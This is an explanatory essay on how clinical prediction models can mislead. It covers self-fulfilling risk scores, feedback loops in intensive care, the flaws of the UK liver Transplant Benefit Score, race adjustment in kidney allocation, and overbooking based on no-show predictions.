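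Removing asthma from the inputs and retraining might not work either. Caruana and colleagues warn that the curves in their model depend on which other inputs are present, because the inputs are correlated. The 46 inputs included wheezing and chronic lung disease, so a retrained model could pick up some of the asthma effect through them.

Whether the original model needs repair depends on its use. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls it a good model for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide treatment. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care, which the model predicts.

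### Risk under past care

For any group of patients with similar records, the risk in the data is a mixture:

recorded risk = (share treated × risk if treated) + (share untreated × risk if untreated)

Suppose that 95 of 100 asthmatic patients went to intensive care, where their risk of death was 5%, and the other five went home, where it was 40%. The recorded risk for the whole group is 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 40%, or about 7%, which is below the 10.9% average in the pneumonia data. A model that predicts 7% for these patients is well calibrated, but a doctor deciding whether to send the next one home needs to know that the risk of death at home is 40%.

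The sepsis models that used antibiotic orders had a treatment among their inputs. In the pneumonia data, treatment affected the outcome, so leaving treatment out of the inputs does not help. The model will still learn from the records of patients who survived because they were treated.

The same mixture can make a condition look hopeless. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a group of patients who received poor care in the past. An accurate model predicts worse outcomes for them than for similar patients who were treated well. If clinicians conclude from this that treatment is futile, the group gets even less care. Doctors already use prognostic scores, such as the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that would probably not help them.

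### Thirty more deaths and a better AUROC

A hypothetical hospital gives a burdensome treatment to all 200 of its patients with a certain disease. Of the 100 patients who have a particular blood marker, 50 die with treatment and 80 would die without it. Of the 100 without the marker, 20 die with treatment. A model trained on these treated patients correctly predicts a 50% risk of death for those with the marker and 20% for the others.

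Doctors then decide that treatment is not worthwhile when the predicted risk is above 40%, so they withhold it from everyone with the marker and keep treating everyone else.

| | All patients treated | Treatment withheld above 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among 100 patients with the marker | 50 | 80 |
| Deaths among 100 patients without it | 20 | 20 |
| Total deaths | 70 | 100 |
| Share of deaths that the model rated high-risk (sensitivity) | 71% | 80% |
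| Share of survivors that it rated low-risk (specificity) | 62% | 80% |
| Share of high-risk patients who died (PPV) | 50% | 80% |
| AUROC | 0.66 | 0.80 |

For a model that gives only two different scores, the AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Thirty more patients have died, and every measure of discrimination in the table has improved. As at the hypothetical cancer centre, withholding the treatment widened the difference in outcomes between the two groups.

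Calibration does reveal a change, because the model predicted 50% for patients with the marker and 80% died. But a hospital might conclude that the model underestimates risk and retrain it on the new data. The retrained model would predict 80% for patients with the marker and 20% for those without, with perfect calibration and an AUROC of 0.80, and doctors would feel more confident about withholding treatment. Because the hospital no longer treats anyone with the marker, it would also have stopped producing the evidence that could prove them wrong.

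*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar problem with ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. In its hypothetical example, a hospital denies ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, including some who have had stem-cell transplants. ECMO may later improve enough to save such patients, but the hospital would not find out because none of them would receive it.

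### When AUROC rises and when it falls

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that such cases are not rare accidents. Their setting is deliberately simple, with one treatment, one binary outcome and one binary patient feature. Before deployment, the hospital treats everyone or no one. Afterwards, it treats only patients whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a threshold, which means only one of the two groups defined by the feature. The mix of patients stays the same.

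They call a deployment harmful if a group of patients has worse outcomes than before, and self-fulfilling if the AUROC stays the same or rises. Since treatment changes for only one group, any change in AUROC must come from that group's outcomes moving towards or away from the other group's. Someone who knows the past policy and the purpose of the score can therefore tell from the change in AUROC whether patients' outcomes improved or worsened.

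| Who gets treatment after deployment | Past policy | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

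The worked example belongs in the top row. There, the treatment helps everyone, and a hospital that used to give it to all patients now reserves it for those with the best outlook. In this setting, the new policy always does harm and the AUROC never falls. This holds whether the model's original AUROC was high or low, so good results in an external validation study do not rule out this harm.

The researchers also simulated many combinations of risk and treatment effect. They found harmful deployments in which the AUROC rose, sometimes by more than 0.1, even when treatment effects were moderate and similar in both groups. The simulations show that ordinary conditions can produce the problem, but not how often hospitals encounter it.

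The table is harder to apply on a real ward, where doctors have usually treated some patients and not others, models use dozens of inputs, and the mix of patients changes from year to year. The definition of harm also counts only the predicted outcome, leaving out side effects and any benefit from giving the freed treatment to someone else. If each ventilator withheld from one patient saves two others, a policy that counts as harmful for the patients who go without could still save lives overall.

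A second theorem applies when a model is well calibrated on past data and a hospital starts to treat patients according to its predictions. The model stays calibrated only if, for each group, either the treatment did not change or the change made no difference to the outcome. A model that is calibrated both before and after deployment has therefore not improved any treatment decision, so a hospital cannot take stable calibration as proof of success.

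Such a model can still be useful for purposes other than guiding treatment. A family may want a reliable forecast, and a hospital can use one to plan its beds. In practice, calibration could also appear stable by chance if care improved while sicker patients arrived. With many inputs, patients who benefited could have the same predicted risk as patients who were harmed, and the two effects could cancel out.

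### Useful alerts that look inaccurate

The bottom row of the table covers the reverse situation, where a prediction prompts care that stops it from coming true. Suppose a ward has no routine response to early signs of deterioration. A new model flags 100 of its 200 patients. Without a response, 40 of the flagged patients and 10 of the others would deteriorate, giving an AUROC of 0.70. Nurses answer the alerts and prevent 30 of the 40 cases. Ten patients now deteriorate in each group, so the PPV falls from 40% to 10% and the AUROC falls to 0.50. A hospital that monitored only these figures might switch off an alert that had helped nurses prevent 30 of the 50 expected deteriorations.

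Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this possibility sheds new light on results such as Michigan's for the first Epic sepsis model, but it seems a weak explanation for them. The model flagged 843 of 2,552 cases and missed the other 1,709. If it could really catch 60% of cases, those 1,709 would be the remaining 40%, and there would have been about 4,270 cases without the alerts. The alerts would have had to prevent about 1,720 cases, twice as many as the 843 flagged cases that still occurred. They may have prevented some, but probably not that many. A hospital that attributes a low AUROC to successful prevention should be able to show that fewer patients fell ill.

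### Predictions of death in intensive care

Decisions to limit or withdraw life support are the clearest place to look for self-fulfilling predictions. *Burying our mistakes* reports that doctors' decisions to limit treatment correlate strongly with their belief that a patient is unlikely to survive, and that as many as 70% of deaths after acute brain injury follow such decisions. In *Clinical outcomes and end-of-life treatment in 596 patients*, a study of brain injuries at two Dutch trauma centres, 123 of the 170 deaths in hospital followed withdrawal of life support.

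These figures do not show how many of the patients could have lived. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes transformative prophecies, which change the outcome, from operative ones, which change only how it comes about. If doctors withdraw support on Tuesday because a patient is predicted to die, the prophecy is operative if the patient would have died on Friday anyway and transformative if the patient would have recovered. The record looks the same in both cases.

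Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, asked experts to judge which patients might have recovered. Of 2,391 patients who were comatose after resuscitation at one American centre, 1,431 died without it being clear what continued treatment would have achieved. In 867 of these cases, doctors withdrew life support because they expected a poor neurological outcome. The other 564 patients died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, and doctors may have limited treatment for some of them too. Small groups drawn from 38 international experts reviewed every case, and each expert estimated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if full treatment had continued.

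The headline figure of 63.8% is the share of cases in which at least one expert put the chance of recovery at 1% or more. All the experts put it at 1% or more in 15.9% of the cases, and at 10% or more in only 18 of the 1,431. The estimates suggest that many patients lost a small chance of recovery and a few lost a substantial one.

Elmer and colleagues acknowledge that the experts' judgements cannot be verified, because nobody knows what would have happened to these patients if treatment had continued. The experts also knew that the patients had died, and had gained their experience in hospitals where withdrawal is common. As a check, the researchers included 30 patients who had recovered and hid their outcomes. No expert gave any of them a chance of recovery of 25% or less. The experts could therefore recognise patients who were going to do well, but this is weak evidence of their accuracy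 in the doubtful cases.

The timing of withdrawal is also a concern. A quarter of the withdrawals for poor neurological prognosis came within 37 hours of the arrest, while a quarter of the patients who woke up took more than 91 hours to do so. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, a review of decisions after severe brain injury, cites a recommendation to wait at least 72 hours. It also mentions patients who recovered well after doctors had delayed withdrawal only to allow organ donation.

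These deaths leave developers with a large gap in the data. Only 26% of the patients in the American study had a recorded good outcome. If continued treatment would have led to recovery in every uncertain case, the figure would have been 86%. Both extremes are implausible, but a developer who trains a model on the recorded outcomes in effect assumes the first, treating each death after withdrawal as proof that the patient could not have survived.

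*Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on the other side. The study followed 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still comatose three days after cardiac arrest and whose life support continued for at least four weeks. A third of them had a good outcome a year later. The usual warning signs were sometimes misleading on their own. For example, 5 of the 29 patients who were tested in the first week and went on to do well had lacked both pupil and corneal reflexes, which together count as one sign. But no patient with two or more warning signs within 14 days had a good outcome.

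The combined signs therefore seem to detect real brain damage, and doctors' pessimism alone does not explain why the predictions come true. However, only 33 patients did well, and finding no errors among 33 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 9%. Goetze and colleagues also say that they cannot fully exclude self-fulfilling bias, and the treating teams knew the test results.

A study of brain haemorrhage comes closer to testing a risk score. *Are do-not-resuscitate orders associated with limitations of care beyond their intended purpose* cites research at several centres where doctors avoided do-not-resuscitate orders for the first five days after a severe haemorrhage. Considerably fewer patients died than predicted by the ICH score, a standard measure of risk after such bleeding, and nearly a third had no more than moderate disability after 90 days. One would expect fewer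 deaths than predicted if the score came from patients whose doctors had often limited care early. But comparing deaths with a prediction gives much weaker evidence than comparing them with a control group, because other aspects of care may also have been better.

Together, these studies make it likely that pessimistic predictions have caused some patients to die, but they do not establish how many. They mostly concern doctors' judgement, and none of them measured deaths caused by introducing a risk score. The harm from self-fulfilling scores therefore has a plausible mechanism but has been shown only in models.

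### Stating the treatment a prediction assumes

The easiest remedy is to state the treatment that a score assumes. "A 7% risk of death" becomes "a 7% risk of death if the hospital treats this patient as it treated similar patients in the past, 95% of whom went to intensive care". A doctor who reads the longer version is less likely to see the score as a reason to send the patient home.

*2-Step Agent* (2026) contains a mathematical example of why this matters. Its outcome is a measure of health, where higher is better, and a perfectly calibrated prediction has the form:

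prediction = patient's starting value + (effect of treatment × average past treatment)

Suppose the starting value is 1 and the prediction is 2. If past patients received one unit of treatment on average, each unit has an effect of 1. If the decision-maker in the example wrongly believes that they received four units, the calculated effect is 0.25 per unit. The decision-maker treats only when the expected effect is above 0.5, so this error leads to withholding a treatment that works. Before seeing the prediction, the decision-maker had correctly intended to treat. Disclosing the average past treatment is enough to restore the correct decision.

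Disclosure prevents a misreading, but the doctor still doesn't know what would happen to an asthmatic patient at home. For that, the model has to estimate the risk separately under each option, which statisticians call prediction under intervention. In the invented hospital, such a model would show a risk of 50% with treatment and 80% without it for patients with the marker. Few doctors who saw both numbers would withhold treatment just because the first is above 40%. Transplant systems face the same task when they estimate survival with and without a transplant.

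### The reasons nobody recorded

Training one model on treated patients and another on untreated ones gives misleading estimates when doctors chose whom to treat for reasons that are missing from the record. Suppose 100 patients with pneumonia have identical records, but 50 of them look ill to an experienced doctor. Admission halves everyone's risk of death. If the patients who look ill are at higher risk and doctors admit only them, comparing the two models' estimates will understate the benefit of admission.

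| | Risk if admitted | Risk at home | Number admitted | Number sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 patients who look ill | 20% | 40% | 40 | 10 |
| 50 patients who look well | 5% | 10% | 10 | 40 |
| Death rate in the records | 17% | 16% | 50 | 50 |

Admission looks slightly dangerous in the records because the doctors admitted mostly the patients who looked ill. The correct figures for the whole group are 12.5% if admitted and 25% if at home. A larger dataset would give the same wrong answer more precisely. A validation study would not expose the error, because each model predicts accurately for the kind of patient it was trained on.

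Statisticians call this unmeasured confounding. Some methods adjust for the reasons doctors recorded, such as blood pressure or oxygen level, but van Amsterdam and colleagues note that they work only where it is credible that no important reason is missing. That is often not credible, because a doctor may have reacted to how a patient looked, what the family said or whether anyone was at home to help. These methods also need some patients of each kind to have received each option. If every patient with a marker was treated, no adjustment can estimate what would happen to them without treatment.

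A randomised trial deals with unrecorded reasons for treatment by assigning treatment at random. If the trial recorded enough about each patient beforehand, a developer can use it to estimate the effect for different kinds of patient. But trials are usually too small to do this for many groups. A trial needs about 430 patients in each arm to detect reliably, in a single group, that admission lowers the risk of death from 10% to 5%. Trials may also leave out the old and frail patients for whom the decision is hardest.

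Some questions will never be tested in a trial. Caruana and colleagues point out that varying patients' care just to get better training data is usually unethical, and no hospital could withdraw life support at random. Researchers have to rely on places where doctors rarely withdraw it, or on studies like the German one. Elmer and colleagues add that even where law or custom rules out withdrawal, doctors may give less intensive treatment to patients they expect to die.

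*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes giving less weight in training to outcomes that an earlier prediction influenced. This would slow the feedback loop in which a model learns from its own effects, but it would leave less data to train on. It would not remove the influence of doctors' own predictions. Patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast were probably unusual in some way that made the doctors hopeful.

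### Looking for hidden treatment effects

A hospital can look for this fault before it uses a score, even if the model is opaque. The tester adds one disease at a time to an invented patient and recalculates the score. When a serious disease lowers the predicted risk, clinicians should explain why. Asthma, chest pain and chronic lung disease would all have stood out in the pneumonia model. The test can miss effects that appear only when inputs are combined, so it is worth repeating with patients of different ages and degrees of illness.

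The tester should also count how many past patients in each band of the score received the treatment. If 97 of 100 did, the only evidence about withholding it comes from three patients. In the invented hospital, the count would have been 100 out of 100 for patients with the marker, so doctors could have seen that the 50% was a prediction for people who get the treatment.

Before deployment, the hospital should write down who gets the treatment now, whose treatment the score is meant to change, and whether success would make the AUROC rise or fall. It also needs a plan for measuring patients' outcomes, preferably comparing them with those of similar patients whose clinicians do not see the score.

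## Ranking patients for a scarce treatment

A model that predicts how each patient would fare with and without a treatment avoids the mistake of the pneumonia scores and ranks patients by benefit instead of need. The UK has offered donor livers on this basis since March 2018, but its score placed many younger adults and people with liver cancer low on the list. The younger adults ranked low mainly because of how many years of survival the score counts, and the people with cancer mainly because of how its designers estimated survival without a transplant.

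### How the Transplant Benefit Score works

NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation in the UK, used to offer livers to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its own patients according to need. In 2018 it began ranking patients nationally. Its web page *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists the aims as gaining more years of life from donated livers and reducing deaths on the waiting list.

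When a liver becomes available, software calculates a Transplant Benefit Score (TBS) for each eligible patient with a compatible blood group and a weight within 20 kg of the donor's. The definition comes from NHS Blood and Transplant's methods paper, *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021):

TBS = expected survival with this liver − expected survival on the list

The score is the number of days a patient is predicted to live with the liver minus the number without it, counting only the next five years, or 1,826 days. A patient predicted to live for 1,600 of those days with the liver and 400 without it scores 1,200. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer, and the transplant centre has 45 minutes to respond.

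The original score used 21 facts about the patient, including age, type of liver disease and blood test results, and 7 about the donor, according to Attia, Rowe and colleagues' 2023 letter to the Lancet, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) lists the 16 patient facts and 6 donor facts in a later version.

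Many transplants bypass the score. The most urgent patients are offered livers first. A random tenth of the livers that reach the ordinary adult list go to patients with less common conditions, whom the scheme ranks by waiting time. Livers from donors declared dead after their hearts stopped go to regional centres, which choose the recipient. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (October 2025) reports that centres accepted 2,389 livers for patients ranked by the score, out of about 6,600 transplants.

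### Equal illness, unequal scores

Attia and co-authors (2024) examined how age affects the score. They took blood results and ages from 1,808 patients whom the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit had assessed since 2002, added synthetic data, and calculated the score's predictions. All the patients were ill enough to join the UK list, which normally requires at least 49 points on UKELD, a measure of liver disease severity based on blood tests.

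| Median | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The older patients were no sicker on this measure, or on two others used abroad, yet their median score was nearly twice as high. Some older patients could reach a score likely to bring an offer while their disease was still too mild to qualify for the list. Many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60, which counts as highly urgent, to reach that score. The American and continental European systems used for comparison favoured neither age group.

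Almost all of the gap comes from the second row of the table. Predicted survival without a transplant differs by 598 days between the age groups, while predicted survival with one differs by only 26 days. The second difference is so small because about 85% of recipients live at least five years, so nearly everyone's expected survival is close to the maximum the score can count (Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*). The score was meant to combine need with the benefit from a particular liver, but in practice it mostly ranks patients by how soon they would die without a transplant.

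### What a five-year limit leaves out

Two patients illustrate the effect of the time horizon, the period over which the outcome is counted. Both have the predicted survival without a transplant from the Scottish study. Suppose the older would live for 10 years after a transplant and the younger for 20.

| | Younger patient | Older patient |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
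| Survival with a transplant (invented) | 7,305 days | 3,652 days |
| Part of that survival within five years | 1,826 days | 1,826 days |
| Benefit over five years | 965 days | 1,563 days |
| Benefit over a lifetime | 6,444 days | 3,389 days |

The older patient gains 598 more days than the younger patient over five years, so the liver goes to the older patient, even though the younger patient's lifetime gain is more than eight years larger. The five-year calculation leaves out 15 of the younger patient's 20 years and 5 of the older patient's 10.

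Extending the horizon to ten years would not reverse the order. The older patient would still lead by 3,389 days to 2,791, and the younger one moves ahead only when the horizon exceeds about eleven and a half years. The lifetime row overstates the younger patient's benefit, because the 861 days came from a model that also stops counting at five years, and some people of that age would live longer than that without a transplant. But their average survival without one would have to be nearly eleven years to erase the difference in this example.

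If the aim is to gain as many years of life as possible, this is a specification failure, because even a perfect forecast of five-year survival would produce the same order. A patient group described the problem in 2015, three years before the scheme began. Narayanan and colleagues quote the group's warning that the cap underestimates what younger patients gain, and the developers' explanation that they chose five years because data were readily available for that period but not for longer.

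Counting a whole lifetime would require predictions decades ahead, and it would often put a 65-year-old with months to live behind a 35-year-old with years. The younger patient in the example has more than two years in which another liver might come. If one does, the harm from missing this liver is the harm done by waiting, which is much smaller than the 17 years in the table. This is a good argument for giving weight to urgency, but it weakens if the younger patient keeps losing to newly listed older patients until there is no time left to wait.

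### When cancer appeared to prolong life

The Lancet letter described a different fault. Attia, Rowe and colleagues simulated patients with chronic liver disease, then added liver cancer to the same patients. Their scores fell, making them less likely to be offered a transplant, because their predicted survival without one rose by a factor of about 2.1 for a small tumour and 1.5 for a large one.

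The letter also reported outcomes for real patients during the scheme's first three years, excluding a pause during the pandemic. The score rarely directed livers to people with cancer. Patients with cancer were 1.58 times as likely as those with chronic liver disease alone to leave the list because they had died or deteriorated (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.06). Because this comparison is between two diseases, it does not show how many of the cancer patients would have survived under the previous system.

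According to a reader's comment on the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, defenders of the score replied that people with cancer often have more stable livers and that the cancer may return after an early transplant. These points could justify giving cancer patients lower priority as a group, but they don't explain why adding a tumour to an otherwise unchanged patient should lengthen that patient's life.

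The more likely explanation is that the designers fitted one set of models to patients with cancer and another to everyone else, so adding a tumour moves a patient from one formula to the other. The cancer formula for survival on the list came from only 660 registrations, and most of those patients had fairly healthy livers. In the updated data, the cancer group's median bilirubin (a waste product that builds up when the liver fails) was 21, compared with 57 in the other group. Only 3% were in hospital when they joined the list, compared with 17%. A formula fitted to such patients may greatly overestimate how long someone with both a tumour and a failing liver would survive on the list. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* describes an alternative benefit score that uses a single model for both groups.

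### Patients who leave the data when they are sickest

Treatment affects who remains on the waiting list, which is a further difficulty for both the cancer models and the others. Until 2018, centres generally gave livers to the patients in greatest need. Those patients then left the list, so nobody could observe how long they would have lived without a transplant.

Suppose 100 people join the liver transplant list. Twenty deteriorate quickly, and all of them would die within a year without a transplant. Eight of the other 80 would also die, so the true one-year risk without a transplant is 28%. Surgeons give livers to 15 of the 20 who deteriorate. The other five die, as do the eight, which makes 13 deaths among the 85 people who never got a liver, or about 15%. A model that treats the 15 transplants as unrelated to the patients' risk will estimate a risk of about 15% for the whole group,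 roughly half the true figure.

The designers knew about this bias, and NHS Blood and Transplant explains that the original models gave extra weight to patients who stayed on the list but resembled those who had received a transplant. In the example, each of the five untreated deaths would count four times, which brings the estimate back to 28%. The method works only if the recorded data distinguish deteriorating patients from stable ones. The analyses that selected the factors for a later update did not use these weights, so some of the bias may have returned.

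The records also contain few patients who wait longer than two years, because most have had a transplant, died or left the list by then. The five-year horizon is too short to capture a transplant's full benefit to a young adult, but longer than the data on survival without a transplant can support. Attia and co-authors (2024) warn that limited follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data may make the benefit predictions inaccurate. Some of the 598-day gap between age groups could therefore come from prediction error, in addition to the effect of the cap.

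### What the agency changed

The models included the year each patient joined the list. The choice of year for new patients seemed minor but had large effects. The designers used the earliest year in the data, so the software treated someone who joined in 2019 as if they had joined in 2006, or in 2009 if they had cancer.

*National Liver Offering Scheme* (NHS Blood and Transplant, 2021) reports how a working group tested alternatives by replaying the scheme's first financial year, with 559 donor livers and 1,194 registrations. Two of the simulations differed only in the assumed year. A cancer patient came first for 3% of livers with the earliest year and 21% with the latest. The choice of year therefore affected how many livers people with cancer would get, although nobody had chosen it for that purpose.

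The group eventually replaced the curves for survival on the list with ones derived from published research. It also updated the data and removed factors that did not help prediction. The table compares its recommended version with a simulation of the original one.

| | Original score | Recommended score |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, or removals because of deterioration | 49 | 48 |
| Livers for which a cancer patient came first | 5% | 15% |
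| Estimated years of life for everyone on the list | 4,086 | 3,886 |

On these estimates, the recommended score ranked cancer patients first three times as often, prevented about the same number of deaths, and resulted in 200 fewer years of life. The working group had rejected several versions with higher totals because they ranked cancer patients first for less than 10% of livers, although these patients made up 21% of the list. That decision was reasonable, and the totals are uncertain because they depend on predicted survival. But the decision shows that the agency was willing to put a fair distribution ahead of the largest total when the patients losing out had cancer.

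It did not make a similar adjustment for age. The next table shows the share of listed patients in each group who received a liver, calculated from the paper's counts.

| | Actual allocation, 2018–19 | Simulation of recommended score |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 17–49 | 41% | 35% |
| Aged 50–59 | 45% | 41% |
| Aged 60 or over | 54% | 64% |
| With liver cancer, any age | 26% | 32% |

The working group acknowledged that more livers would go to older patients and attributed this to the higher priority for cancer patients, who tend to be older. That can explain only part of the increase, because the simulation gave 39 more livers to people aged 60 or over than the actual allocation did, but only 16 more to people with cancer. Another reason may be that centres sometimes decline a liver for the top-ranked patient, whereas the simulation follows the ranking.

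The update took effect on 4 October 2022 and kept the five-year definition. On 23 May 2023, after discussions in its monitoring committee and liver advisory group, the agency set the weight for being a hospital inpatient to zero in the models for patients without cancer. Inpatient status is awkward to use in a ranking because it depends partly on a doctor's decision to admit the patient. The US system stopped using hospitalisation to rank liver patients when it adopted a new severity score in 1996, according to *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*. The British policy of 2025 still lists inpatient status among the score's 16 patient factors, so readers can't necessarily tell from a published list of inputs which ones affect the result.

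### The case for the score

The score's defenders can cite the evaluation of the scheme's first two years by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. Deaths on the waiting list fell significantly, and patients survived longer after joining the list than patients had before the change. Attia and co-authors (2024), who criticise how the score treats age, also accept that short-term deaths on the list fell and that death rates became equal across ages. Someone who thinks a fair system should give every patient the same chance of surviving the wait could see those equal rates as a success.

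The agency's ninety-month review makes a longer comparison possible. These percentages combine its yearly counts for adults on the non-emergency list.

| Year of joining the list | Transplant within one year | Died or deteriorated too far within one year | Same, within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–17, before the scheme | 67% | 11% | 13% (2014–16) |
| 2018–20 | 72% | 7% | 9% |
| 2020–21, during the pandemic | 61% | 12% | 14% |
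| 2021–24 | 60% | 9% | 12% (2021–23) |

The good results of 2018–20 are hard to credit to the score alone, because more patients also received a transplant within a year. Narayanan and colleagues also suggest that the score may measure need better than its predecessor did, and that the move from regional to national sharing may have helped very ill patients in regions with few livers. The years since 2021 are in some ways better evidence for the scheme, because fewer patients died or deteriorated than before it began, even though fewer got a liver within a year. After two years, however, the advantage over the old system is only about one percentage point, so some deaths may have been delayed rather than prevented.

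The review's statistical tests indicate that the mix of people receiving livers from brain-dead donors changed between periods, both by age (p = 0.0007) and by disease (p = 0.001). The ages of people joining the list barely changed, so they cannot explain the shift in recipients' ages. The share of adults joining the list who had cancer fell from 20% to 17%, which may explain some of the shift in disease. These tests do not show which groups gained, or separate the score's influence from that of the pandemic and the supply of livers.

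Raj Prasad, a transplant surgeon in Leeds, made a more general defence in the Lancet in 2023, arguing that when there are too few livers, any adjustment helps one patient by harming another. The old system also favoured some patients, namely the sickest and those who lived in regions with more livers. This is a sound reply to anyone who wants a neutral ranking, but it is also a reason for the agency to say openly whom it favours. The scheme's public aim was to gain more years of life, and a young adult who read it would not have guessed that most of the years they could gain did not count.

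### Lost waiting time for a kidney

An estimate can also distort a ranking by delaying a patient's entry to it. In the US, priority for a kidney transplant depends heavily on waiting time. For adults who are not yet on dialysis, waiting time starts only once their estimated kidney function is 20 or lower (healthy young adults have about 100). Laboratories usually estimate kidney function from age, sex and creatinine, a waste product in the blood.

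CKD-EPI, a widely used equation from 2009, also multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. In the studies behind it, Black participants had higher creatinine on average than other participants with the same measured kidney function. If two patients have a result of 18 before the race adjustment, a White patient starts to accumulate waiting time, but a Black patient's result becomes 20.9, and waiting time starts only when the unadjusted result drops to about 17.3. If kidney function falls by 3 points a year, a Black patient reaches the cutoff about 11 months later than a White patient with identical blood tests.

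In 2021, a task force of two American kidney societies recommended a new equation for estimating kidney function that does not use race. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the US allocation rules, banned race-based estimates for kidney candidates in 2022. From January 2023 it also required transplant programmes to find Black candidates whose waiting time should have started earlier and credit them with the lost time. This corrected the ranking for people still on the list but could not help those who had died while waiting.

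### Checks for a ranking

Adding one disease at a time to a patient's record would have exposed the asthma pattern in the pneumonia model. For a ranking, the tester should vary every input and check the patient's new position, using a real waiting list and several real donors, because a fall of 50 points might move a patient down one place or forty. Clinicians should write down beforehand in which direction, and roughly how far, they expect each change to move the patient. Adding a tumour to a patient's record would have exposed the cancer fault before 2018. Reading the weights in the formulas probably would not have exposed it, because the fault appeared only when a patient moved from one formula to the other. The tester should also vary settings that nobody thinks of as medical facts, such as the assumed year of joining the list.

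An unwelcome result may be correct. An older patient, for example, may have less time to live than a younger one with equally severe liver disease. Some changes to the inputs also produce patients who could hardly exist, such as someone with advanced liver failure and perfect blood results, and the model's output for them means little.

The second check is for patients who cannot get an offer however ill they become. For each age group and disease, the tester makes the blood results steadily worse, up to the worst values seen in living patients, and notes when the score reaches the level that has recently brought offers. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times that nobody under 45 could score high enough. According to Narayanan and colleagues, NHS Blood and Transplant replied that in three years 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score,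 and another 285 through other routes. Some younger patients could therefore get an offer through the score, but we can't tell from these figures how ill they had to be.

The agency should also report the other routes to a transplant separately. These include the super-urgent list and livers from donors whose hearts had stopped, which carry about twice the risk of failure, according to the agency's policy. A centre that uses these livers to help young adults with low scores may be giving them a worse transplant than older patients get through the ranking.

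Patients can run some of these tests themselves if they have a calculator for the score. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old on the UK list, found out how much age affected her score by using a web version built by the team of Ewen Harrison, a surgeon who co-wrote the Lancet letter. She did not need to understand the formula to do this, though health service staff had told her that she would not understand an explanation.

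Finally, the agency that runs the ranking should publish the time horizon it uses and explain why. It should rank the same patients over one year, five years, ten years and a lifetime, show which groups move up or down, and state its assumptions where the data run out. If it chose its horizon because longer records do not exist, it can start collecting them and set a date for revisiting the choice. It should repeat all these checks after every software change, including changes meant for other organs. In September 2019, an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes introduced an untested change to the liver scheme. That change altered how many patients appeared in the ranking until the agency removed it eight days later.

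## Setting the threshold and deciding what follows from a high score

Most hospital scores need a cutoff, unlike a liver ranking, where each organ goes to the first suitable patient whose centre accepts it. Someone has to choose the score at which staff act and the action they take. The people who make these choices often had no part in building the model, and the same accurate prediction can help or harm patients depending on what they decide.

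### Overbooking, reminders and rides

Clinics often use machine learning to predict which patients will miss an appointment. When the predicted risk is high, they commonly overbook, giving two patients the same slot and expecting one to stay away.

Suppose a clinic has to fit four patients into three 20-minute slots. Two of them have a 40% risk of not coming and the other two have a 10% risk. If the clinic books the two high-risk patients into the same slot, both will turn up 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), compared with 81% for the two low-risk patients. Whenever both come, one of them waits 20 minutes, so the average wait is about 7 minutes for the high-risk pair and about 16 for the low-risk pair. Software that minimises waiting will therefore pair the high-risk patients, and any waiting will fall on those who keep their appointments, as 60% of them do.

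*Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani, Harris and colleagues, 2019) studied this problem at a large specialty clinic whose Black patients missed appointments more often than its other patients. Standard scheduling methods minimize a weighted sum of patients' waiting time and the doctor's overtime and idle time. With the clinic's data, these methods made Black patients wait about 30% longer than others. The figure appears to come from applying the methods to the data, so it is closer to modelled harm than to measured harm. It also describes only one clinic, although INFORMS, the journal's publisher, presents it as a finding about doctors' offices in general in its press release *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021).

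The disparity can arise without any error in the model, because the groups did differ in how often they came. Samorani and co-authors therefore kept the predictions and changed the scheduling rule to minimise the waiting time of whichever racial group would wait longest. In the small example, if both high-risk patients were Black and the others were not, the clinic might pair one patient from each group. The average wait would rise from 7 minutes to 11, but the waiting would no longer fall on one group alone. A full day's schedule offers many more arrangements, and with the real clinic's data the rule eliminated the disparity while scheduling about as efficiently as the standard method. Some of the waiting presumably moved to other patients, or became overtime or idle time for the doctor.

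The rule requires a clinic to use patients' race in scheduling. Some clinics will be unwilling to do this, and it may raise legal questions. The researchers also tried methods that ignored race, but none achieved both fairness and efficiency.

A clinic can avoid much of this dilemma by using the same score to help people attend. The table uses invented costs and effects and assumes each kept appointment is worth $200.

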